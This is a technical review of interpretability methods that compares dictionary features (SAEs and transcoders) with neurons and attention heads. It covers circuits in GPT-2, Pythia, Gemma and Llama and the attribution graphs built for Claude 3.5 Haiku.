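Goodfire's ranking also differs from Hanna and colleagues' because an attribution score counts a neuron's or feature's whole contribution, whereas patching with the 01 sentence assigns no importance to a neuron whose activation is the same for both start years. Feature 425104 could therefore rank highly by attribution but near the bottom in a patching experiment.

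Some evidence suggests that the choice of features matters. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained a transcoder for MLP layer 10 alone and ranked its features by how much their activations varied over 100 start years. The top three respond to particular ranges of start years and promote the years that follow. When the researchers kept up to 23 of the most variable features and set the rest to zero, the model did better than with the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally, made performance drop sharply.

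This shows that dictionary features can resemble the expected mechanism, but it doesn't isolate the effect of using one prompt. Ranking features by variance guarantees that the selected ones respond to the start year, and a single-layer transcoder may learn different features from a cross-layer one.

Goodfire's researchers suggest another explanation, that the features can be understood only together. This must be partly true, because no single row-scaling unit can compute greater-than. But it is equally true of the neurons, so it cannot explain why the two sets of heatmaps differ. Interactions could explain more of the mismatch if one feature changes how active later features are, because a heatmap of direct effects doesn't show those changes.

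The remaining explanation is that the dictionary divides the computation differently from GPT-2. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose there are only four years, and a layer must lower the score of every year up to and including the start year by 1. Four units can do this in at least two ways:

| Method | When unit 3 is active | What unit 3 lowers | Units active for start year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
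| Thresholds | Start year 3 or 4 | Year 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Lookup table | Start year 3 | Years 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |

The lookup table and the thresholds give identical outputs for every start year. The lookup table needs only one active unit at a time, so a sparsity penalty favours it even if the network uses thresholds. Lindsey and colleagues likewise think the narrow features probably result from how sparse transcoders are trained.

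Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, produced such a case by training a transcoder to imitate a network that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature that activated on that input and output the answer for it directly, a shortcut the original network did not have.

Cross-layer transcoders can also depart from the model by replacing a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step computations, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates in a small Boolean network. Something similar may have happened here. Feature 425104 is in layer 8, where GPT-2's own MLP layer has no direct greater-than pattern and works mostly through later layers. The feature can write directly to the outputs of those later layers, so its heatmap may include work that GPT-2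 does in layers 9 to 11. If the feature numbers run layer by layer, all nine features that Goodfire describes start in layers 7 to 9, whereas the neurons in the comparison are in layer 10.

Results from other models point the same way, though not conclusively. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 single-layer transcoders and found that features closely matching one neuron make up over half of feature activity in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs. In a preliminary study of two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less. However, a dictionary's features can still reveal the neurons that do arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B, the features that mattered for addition matched known neurons, and removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

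Selection probably explains the features that ignore the start year, and sparsity probably explains the very narrow ones. Nobody has yet separated the effects of selection and sparsity in GPT-2.

### An experiment to tell them apart

The experiment should change the units but keep the sentences and the ranking method the same. For every start year from 02 to 98, researchers could score all the neurons and cross-layer features in layers 8 to 11 by patching in their values from the 01 sentence. They could repeat this with single-layer transcoders, then rank everything again using only the sentence about 1711.

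Selection explains the mismatch if the features ranked highest across all the sentences respond to the start year much as neurons do, but those ranked highest on a single sentence do not. To test for interactions, researchers could remove features from GPT-2 singly and in pairs, letting later layers respond. Interactions matter if the effect of removing a pair differs from the sum of the effects of removing each feature alone.

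If the features instead stay narrow under the fairer ranking but their summed heatmap matches that of the neurons, the dictionary divides the computation differently, and two tests can help show whether its divisions exist in GPT-2. One is to retrain the dictionary from other random starting points. If the range from 6 to 14 becomes 9 to 20, the boundary probably comes from training. A second test is to make small changes to an MLP layer's input and compare how the layer and its replacement respond, because a lookup table and a set of thresholds can agree on every whole year but differ in between.

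## Subject–verb agreement: dictionary features and neurons compared

A present-tense English verb must agree in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Researchers have long used this rule to test whether language models track grammatical structure, because other nouns can stand between the subject and the verb. Two teams used it to compare dictionary features with neurons. They worked with the same four sentence templates but reached different conclusions.

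| Template | Text the model sees | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "The parents" | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers" | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | "The athlete that the managers like" | does | do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | "The secretaries near the cars" | have | has |

Each sentence has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". A model could solve the first two templates by matching the verb to the nearest noun. That rule wrongly gives "do" in the third example, and it fails in the fourth template whenever the two nouns differ in number.

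### How to build a sparse feature circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, looked for circuits of SAE features in Pythia-70M, a very small model, and in Google's Gemma-2-2B. They used separate SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at each layer. Because an SAE's features and error term add up exactly to the original activation, both can be nodes in a graph of the model itself. The method has four steps:

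1. Run the model on a sentence and on its partner, and store every feature activation and error term at every token position.
2. Estimate each node's indirect effect when it takes its value from the partner sentence. For "The teacher" and "The teachers", the score is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
3. Average the effects over all the sentence pairs, and keep the nodes whose average effect, positive or negative, is larger than a threshold.
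4. Estimate the effects along the edges between nodes in a similar way, and keep the edges above a second threshold.

Lowering the thresholds gives a larger circuit. For step 2, if a node has the value a on the original sentence and a′ on its partner, the cheapest estimate is

effect ≈ (a′ − a) × (slope of the score at a)

One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for all the nodes at once. But a single slope is misleading if the score doesn't change in a straight line. Suppose the score stays at 0 until a reaches 1, then rises by 1 for every further unit. Moving a from 0 to 3 raises the score by 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

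Marks and colleagues found that this estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the slope at ten values between a and a′. In the example, the slope is 1 at seven of the ten values, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, close to the true effect.

### The first comparison with neurons

Marks and colleagues then repeated the procedure with neurons instead of features. The feature circuits were much smaller.

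| Model | Feature-circuit nodes that explain most of the performance | Neurons needed to explain half of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 100 | About 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 500 | About 50,000 |

Ablating only a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task. Getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The node counts favor feature circuits, because an error term counts as one node although it is a whole vector, while a neuron is a single number. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, so they also tested feature circuits without error terms. Removing the error terms of the attention and MLP layers did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and capped the performance of circuits of any size. In an earlier version of the paper,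 Marks and colleagues (2024) reported that the error terms made up only 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations, so a dictionary can reconstruct most of an activation and still miss something the model needs.

The scores also leave out the first third of each circuit. Nodes in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences didn't contain the same words as the sentences used to find the circuit. The comparison therefore doesn't test how the model recognizes a plural noun.

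Marks and colleagues labelled the features in small circuits for agreement across a relative clause, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. In both models, some features detect the number of the main subject and generally promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and help move the number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma also has features that switch on at the main noun of a phrase and stay on until the phrase ends, which keeps the noun's number available. Each model reuses much of its circuit for agreement across prepositional phrases.

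This is a plausible account of how a model could skip the wrong noun, and labelling whole heads would probably not have revealed the role of clause boundaries. But Marks and colleagues kept both circuits small enough to label by hand, so each had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which leaves about four fifths of the behaviour unexplained.

### Removing a bias by hand

Marks and colleagues ran a more practical test of the labels, checking whether a person could use them to choose which nodes to remove. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), aims to stop a classifier from using a clue that it should ignore.

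The researchers trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the internal activations of Pythia and Gemma. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The researchers found a feature circuit for each classifier and read examples of text that activated each feature. They judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's to be irrelevant to the profession, and set those features to zero. They then retrained the final part of the classifier on the same biased data.

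The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender instead of the profession, so 50% means it ignores gender. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. All figures are percentages.

| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
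|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neurons removed using the test labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining did almost as well as training on balanced data, although the researchers used no biographies of male nurses or female professors to make the correction. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the human judgements mattered. In Gemma, removing the features also damaged the classifier's ability to recognize professions, so it needed retraining.

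Marks and colleagues tried to do the same with neurons but gave up, because they could interpret essentially none of them. They then gave the neuron method an unfair advantage by using the balanced data to pick the neurons most responsible for the gender bias. This still worked much less well than using features, because the same neurons also helped to identify the profession. Judged by whether parts can be changed separately, only the features were fine-grained enough for this task.

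### Two meanings of "neuron"

In a footnote, Marks and colleagues define a neuron as any coordinate of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinear function has just acted on it. Their neurons therefore include the coordinates of MLP outputs and of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues argue that researchers should instead use the hidden activations inside the MLP as the baseline.

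What an MLP layer computes depends on the axes along which its nonlinear function is applied. Suppose an MLP has two hidden units with inputs (1, −1), and the function sets negative numbers to zero. The activations are (1, 0). If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees before applying the function, they become (√2, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The architecture therefore favours one set of axes for the hidden activations, which researchers call a privileged basis, and this makes training more likely to align useful quantities with those axes.

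An MLP's output has no such axes. It is the sum

m = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

where each h is the activation of one neuron and each d is the vector that the neuron writes. A typical d has nonzero values in nearly all of its coordinates. If one neuron carries the number of the subject, we can patch that neuron alone, but to make the same change in the output we must patch thousands of coordinates.

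Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four templates, using 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 to evaluate it. With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. The activations' attribution scores were also more extreme, so a few neurons accounted for more of the total effect. Most of the gap between neurons and features in this comparison therefore came from using MLP outputs instead of activations, though the activation circuits were still somewhat larger than the feature circuits.

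### Relevance patching

To close the remaining gap, Arora and colleagues changed the method of ranking neurons. Integrated gradients needs several backward passes and can be noisy in deep models. They used relevance patching (RelP), which needs one backward pass and scores a neuron by

score = (v − v′) × (slope of the logit difference in a simplified model)

where v is the neuron's activation on the original sentence and v′ its activation on the partner. The simplified model gives exactly the same output on the original sentence, but it treats some quantities as constants when calculating the slope:

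- In the rescaling steps, the number that each vector is divided by stays fixed.
- In attention, the attention weights stay fixed.
- In the MLP's nonlinear function, which multiplies its input z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z, that number stays fixed.

The remaining nonlinear operation is the multiplication in Llama's gated MLP layers, where each hidden activation is the product of two quantities that both depend on the layer's input. Doubling the input therefore quadruples the product. For example, if the activation is x² and the input x is 3, the activation is 9. The slope is 2x, or 6, so multiplying the slope by the input gives a credit of 18, twice the actual activation. RelP corrects this by halving the slope at every such product. Without this "half rule", an effect that passes through three MLP layers would get eight times the credit it should.

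With RelP, about 200 of the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. These scores come from ablations in the original model, so they don't depend on the simplifications being accurate. RelP improved the circuits of MLP-output features only slightly, which left neurons and features about equal. The neuron circuits also stayed small when the researchers ranked neurons without using the partner sentences. Results for Gemma-2-2B were similar, so the disagreement with Marks and colleagues isn't just due to a difference between models.

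### Small circuits and readable circuits

The result removes the argument that dictionary features are preferable because circuits of neurons have to be much larger. Neurons also have the advantage of having no error terms. But a small circuit isn't necessarily readable, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

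Arora and colleagues started from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and pruned the edges between them. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%, and a graph of that size is too large for anyone to read, even if every neuron in it has a clear label.

Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for sentences with a prepositional phrase, and the neurons' labels varied with position. At the subject and the preposition, the important neurons were mostly in the middle layers and tracked the noun's number. At the last word before the verb, they were in very late layers and tracked the verb's number. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, as expected in an agreement circuit.

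Other neurons are harder to interpret. The highest-scoring neuron just before the verb activates positively on the English pronoun "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. The highest-scoring neuron at the subject activates negatively on plural subjects in English, but an automatic description of its positive activations mentions only the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can"). A researcher who relied on that description would miss the neuron's connection with plurals.

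Arora and colleagues intervened on labelled groups of neurons in a circuit for naming state capitals, but for agreement they only inspected the labels. They also did not repeat SHIFT. Marks and colleagues had found that human raters considered features more interpretable than neurons, but they used their own broad definition of a neuron. It is therefore still unknown whether people could use hidden activations to remove the gender bias. A circuit averaged over many sentences may also hide variation between them, since Li and Subramani found that few neurons recur from one example of a task to the next.

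### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Because Arora and colleagues' nodes are all MLP neurons, their circuits leave out the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) combined MLP neurons and attention heads in a circuit for Pythia-1B. They also used RelP, and built the circuit from phrases such as "The guard near the doctors".

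| Nodes | Position | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Ten neurons in layers 1–12 | Subject | Respond to plural nouns, and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words |
| Head 13.7 | Last word before the verb | Carries the number of the subject to this position |
| Three neurons in layer 14 | Last word before the verb | Promote the right form of the verb |
| Five neurons in layers 14 and 15 | Last word before the verb | Promote the wrong form |

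Ablating the five opposing neurons strengthened the model's preference for the correct verb by 24.7%. These neurons resemble the negative name movers in indirect object identification.

Yao and colleagues measured the circuit by its necessity and sufficiency. Let G be the average log probability of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. On the original sentences, G was 3.48. When the researchers replaced the circuit's activations with their averages, G fell to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity is

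(3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78%

For sufficiency, they gave the circuit its activations from the partner sentence, where the other verb is correct. G fell to −2.29. A complete switch to the partner's answer would have brought it to −3.48, so the sufficiency is

(3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

This is an easier test than faithfulness in one respect, because the rest of the model keeps running normally. We therefore can't conclude that 18 neurons do nearly the same job as Arora and colleagues' 200.

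Yao and colleagues divided the head further, using distributed alignment search to find a single direction in its 256-dimensional output that carries grammatical number. Patching this direction had a sufficiency of 71%, compared with 68% for the whole head, and patching everything except the direction had almost no effect. This result is more reassuring than that of Makelov and colleagues, who found a direction in GPT-2's MLP layer 8 that had a large effect although patching the whole layer did not. For agreement, one direction is a better node than the head because it leaves out 255 dimensions that hardly matter.

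### The choices behind the circuit

The small size of the circuit is partly the result of choices that Yao and colleagues made by hand, and they describe these openly:

- They added a few hand-picked neurons to the candidates from RelP, which gave 21, and then removed the three that mattered least.
- They considered only certain layers and positions. Everything in this restricted area together had a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%, so the circuit captures nearly all of the effect there with about one six-thousandth of the neurons.
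- They left out the first MLP layer because ablating it at the subject damages the model's predictions too broadly. They suggest that this layer may create the information about number that the circuit then transports.
- They left out head 15.2 and the neurons at the preposition, although both carry some information about number.

Picking the neurons by hand probably made little difference, because all 18 were also among the top 35 in the automatic rankings. The restricted area matters more. Yao and colleagues describe the circuit as a sparse account of one route through the model, and don't claim it is the complete mechanism or the smallest possible circuit.

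The circuit also works on sentences other than those used to find it. On 80 examples from Wikipedia, its necessity was 73% and its sufficiency 82%. It also worked with new nouns, new verbs and relative clauses. But adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", reduced its sufficiency to 42%. The neurons at the last position may be specific to verbs that directly follow a noun phrase, in which case the model needs other neurons after an adverb. The circuit for indirect object identification similarly failed on sentences that didn't fit its fixed token positions.

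The number of neurons a circuit needs can also fall more than tenfold during training while the model's behavior stays much the same. Early in training, after 2,000 steps, Pythia-1B already chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, and reaching 50% on both measures took about 555 neurons at the subject. By the end of training it took about 31, although accuracy had slipped to 94.8%. The main route had also moved from two heads in layer 15 to head 13.7. Most of the ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M showed a similar decline in the number of neurons, with some reversals.

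### Training a model to have sparse circuits

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models so that their own units could serve as the nodes of small circuits. They forced most of each model's weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. Their nodes include single neurons and single channels of attention heads, and every edge is a nonzero weight. On 20 simple tasks in Python code, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted its training text equally well. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Another counts open brackets by averaging over the text, so the researchers predicted, correctly, that very long lists would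 make the model close too few. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, and making the weights sparser at a fixed model size makes the model less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. On harder tasks, a concept is often still spread over several nodes that also do other things.

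## Attribution graphs, which mix features, attention heads and error terms

Attribution graphs show how information moves between token positions, which Arora and colleagues' circuits of neurons do not. Most of their nodes are features and error terms, and attention heads are part of the edges, not nodes. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at the AI company Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Each graph explains a prediction on a single prompt, so it doesn't need a second sentence for comparison.

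### Replacing the MLP layers

Researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If mᵢ is the output of the MLP in layer i, the transcoder's estimate of it is

m̂ᵢ = D₁ᵢf₁ + D₂ᵢf₂ + … + Dᵢᵢfᵢ

where fₖ lists the activations of the features that read at layer k, and Dₖᵢ is a learned matrix containing what those features write to layer i. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active at each token.

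Substituting these estimates for the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts, although these excluded the easiest ones. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the error term, eᵢ = mᵢ − m̂ᵢ, at every layer and token position. They also freeze the attention weights and the rescaling denominators at their values from the original model's run. The corrected model then produces exactly the same logits as the original on that prompt.

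Freezing these values also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. Ge and colleagues froze attention weights for the same reason in their work on indirect object identification, but discarded the error terms.

### Nodes and edges

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a public version of the method that works on models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its graphs have the same four kinds of node as the original's.

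| Node | What it is | Incoming edges | Outgoing edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The starting vector of one token in the prompt | No | Yes |
| Feature | One active feature at one token position | Yes | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder misses at one layer and position | No | Yes |
| Output | The logit of one likely next token | Yes | No |

The weight of the edge from feature s to feature t is

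weight = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s on this prompt, and wₛₜ is how strongly one unit of s would affect t. To calculate wₛₜ, suppose s writes the vector d at one position, t reads along the direction v at a later position, and there is one attention layer between them. Head h multiplies d by a matrix Mₕ, which combines its value and output matrices, and scales the result by its attention weight αₕ. Adding up the heads gives

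wₛₜ = α₁(v·M₁d) + α₂(v·M₂d) + …

If s has an activation of 2, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a v·Md of 1 contributes 2 × 0.9 × 1 = 1.8, and a head with an attention weight of 0.2 and a v·Md of 3 contributes 2 × 0.2 × 3 = 1.2. The graph combines these contributions into one edge with a weight of 3 and doesn't show either head.

When the two features are at the same position, wₛₜ also includes v·d, because whatever s writes stays in the residual stream. When there are more layers between them, wₛₜ sums over every path from s to t, and each step of a path either stays in the stream or passes through a head. The weights of all edges into a feature add up to its activation before the threshold that determines whether it is active.

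Ameisen and colleagues chose finer units than attention heads and MLP layers because large components play many unrelated roles across different texts. But they kept the heads whole and moved them into the edges instead of dividing them into smaller nodes, which avoids having to label each head.

### Pruning a graph

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating how much each node influences the output:

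1. Make every edge weight positive, then divide the weights of the edges into each node by their total, so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
2. Multiply the shares along every path between two nodes and add up the paths. This gives B = A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. Rank the nodes by their influence on the output, and keep the highest-ranked ones that together account for 80% of the total.
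4. Recalculate the influence in the smaller graph, and keep the edges that account for 98% of what remains.

This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 edges. The 80% and 98% are arbitrary, and the choice makes a large difference. For the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", the results were as follows:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
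|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Ignoring the signs of the edges lets a feature that opposes the answer stay in the graph, whereas Ge and colleagues' pruning removes every feature that lowers the output. The disadvantage is that inputs of 5 and −5 both count as influential even though they cancel.

### The replacement and completeness scores

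Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts at the input tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score, shown in the table, averages the share of each node's incoming influence that does not come directly from an error node, giving more weight to nodes that influence the output more.

For example, suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature F and 20% from an error node, and F gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and F a weight of 0.8, so the score is

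(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 0.67

Completeness gives credit for each step that features explain, whereas the replacement score requires an unbroken path back to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for graphs of one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", built with transcoders of 10 million features and pruned with the default settings:

| Dictionary | Replacement score | Completeness score |
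|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| A separate transcoder for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The two dictionaries explain single steps almost equally well here, but separate transcoders give longer paths on average, and each extra step can add error. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, 64% of the influence (0.8²) can be traced back over two steps, but only 41% (0.8⁴) over four. Across a larger set of prompts, switching from separate to cross-layer transcoders improved the average scores more than any other change of method.

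Shorter paths are easier to read, but they can hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 3.7 steps with separate transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. One path from the separate transcoders had seven steps, all of them Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. The longer graph also contained a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model works this way, the shorter graph misrepresents it. A higher replacement score therefore doesn't guarantee a more faithful description.

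### What an error node explains

An error node makes the arithmetic exact but has no interpretation. The exactness proves little, because the corrected model would reproduce every logit perfectly even if the transcoder had no features. The transcoder's estimates would all be zero, and the error terms would equal the full MLP outputs.

The scores are therefore more informative than the match. On the prompt about examiner interviews, the replacement score of 0.61 means the graph cannot trace 39% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. For the separate transcoders, the figure is 63%. Newer training methods have not removed the problem. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a cross-layer transcoder divide a fixed number of active features among the layers of Qwen3-8B-Base. Their best scores were 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, so about 38% of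 the influence still came from errors. The transcoder missed 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs on average, and the middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. Scores can be higher on smaller models, and the transcoders that *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* used for GPT-2 scored above 0.8.

An error node has no incoming edges, so a researcher tracing the computation backwards has to stop there. Ameisen and colleagues write that such nodes "pop out of nowhere". In the real model, the missing part of an MLP's output does depend on earlier tokens, but the graph doesn't show how.

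Error nodes sometimes hide the whole explanation. In one case, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, writing the request in scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what activated the refusal features. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text like this. In their joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that errors also hide the important circuits in many other graphs.

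Error terms can matter to the behaviour. Marks and colleagues found that removing them from grammar circuits severely disrupted the model. But that result does not show what role an error node plays. An error node contains everything the dictionary missed at that point, which may include several unrelated signals, so in most cases it is probably too coarse to be given a role.

Errors also limit how well the graph predicts the effects of interventions. The corrected model keeps every error term constant, but in the original model a change to one feature can alter later errors. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by perturbing both models in the same way. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the models diverged more in later layers. They also removed each feature from the original model on 20 prompts. The graph's estimates of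 influence ranked the effects on later features fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. These results support using the graph to form hypotheses, particularly about short chains, but each hypothesis still needs to be tested with its own intervention.

One way to eliminate the errors is to use neurons as nodes, because they add up exactly to the MLP's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph with all the neurons has a replacement score of 1. However, the score measures only whether influence passes through nodes other than errors, not whether anyone can interpret those nodes.

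Making the dictionary's predictions more accurate doesn't necessarily help either. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 so that the replacement model's predictions were closer to the original's. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the "Sally" logit at the end. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why the attention heads attended to that name rather than another word.

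In the central step of the task, an induction head finds "Sally" because an earlier head has marked it as the word after "Aunt". The attribution graph includes the resulting attention weight only as a factor in an edge. If the head puts 0.9 of its attention on "Sally", the edge contains a factor of 0.9, and no other edge shows what produced it. Ameisen and colleagues concede that older methods could explain this case better.

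The graph for a question about when the Second World War ended has the same problem. The options were (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answered "B". The graph traces this answer back to features on option B but doesn't show how the model determined that B was correct.

Freezing attention is less of a problem when it is obvious where the heads should attend. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", features for the last three words of the name promote their initials, but "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend, so even a graph that explains most of an answer can understate the influence of part of the prompt.

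### Explaining attention with pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to include the causes of attention. A head's attention score for two positions is xᵀΩy, the same expression that singular value decomposition splits into 64 pieces in GPT-2. If an SAE instead rewrites the residual-stream vectors x and y as sums of features, multiplying out the sums gives

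score = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢyⱼ(dᵢᵀΩdⱼ) + terms containing a constant or an error

where xᵢ and yⱼ are the activations of features i and j, and dᵢ and dⱼ are their directions. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. A hundred active features at each position would give 10,000 pairs, so researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

Researchers also need to know which heads produced each edge. This is difficult with transcoder features, because many paths can connect two features that are several layers apart. At each layer of GPT-2, a path can go through one of 12 heads or directly through the residual stream, so five layers give 13⁵ = 371,293 paths, before counting the different positions a path can pass through. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAE features in the residual stream at every layer, so that edges connect only adjacent layers and each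 head's share of an edge is easy to calculate.

A drawback of this solution is that the edges now cross the original MLP layers, whose effects are not linear. Kamath and colleagues also tried two kinds of dictionary for attention that would have let them keep transcoders for the MLP layers, but the dictionaries' errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

For "Aunt Sally", they found that the heads copying the name responded both to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles. Earlier heads, which responded to first names that follow a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", had moved the information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally".

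Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the attention scores of the important heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. They had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because other heads otherwise compensate, as they do in indirect object identification.

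In the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to option B because of features for correct answers. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly. But they could not fully explain how the model recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions.

### When the head carries the information

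Kamath and colleagues also found a case where the choice of head matters more than the features it reads. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked if a banana is yellow and "No" when asked if it is red. In both cases, the answer features received input from features on "banana", and the small differences between those inputs did not explain the different answers.

The difference was in the heads that carried the edges. One set attended to "banana" when the stated colour matched, and another did so when it did not. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the attention scores of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also change the answer. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

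An ordinary attribution graph adds the two sets of heads together inside its edges, so it cannot show this mechanism. For this behaviour, whole heads are more useful units than the features they read. However, Kamath and colleagues assigned these roles on particular prompts and do not expect them to be the heads' only roles. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a tool for examining what a head does across many kinds of text.

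The method explains only attention scores, not the weights the softmax produces from them. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because something lowers the scores of the alternatives. Researchers can look for such effects in the negative terms, but only by hand. The SAE errors also leave part of each score unexplained. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances (2026)* instead uses contrastive covariances to find interpretable parts of the query and key vectors, and measures how much of the score those parts leave unexplained.

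### Learned attention features and sparse attention

Another repair is to learn features for attention itself. One of the dictionaries Kamath and colleagues tried is the multi-token transcoder, the attention counterpart of an MLP transcoder. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, each feature activates at the position it reads from and moves information according to its own attention pattern. That pattern is a weighted combination of the patterns of the model's heads, so one feature can represent a job that several heads share. But because the feature's pattern is built from those of the original heads, it doesn't by itself explain why those heads attend where they do.

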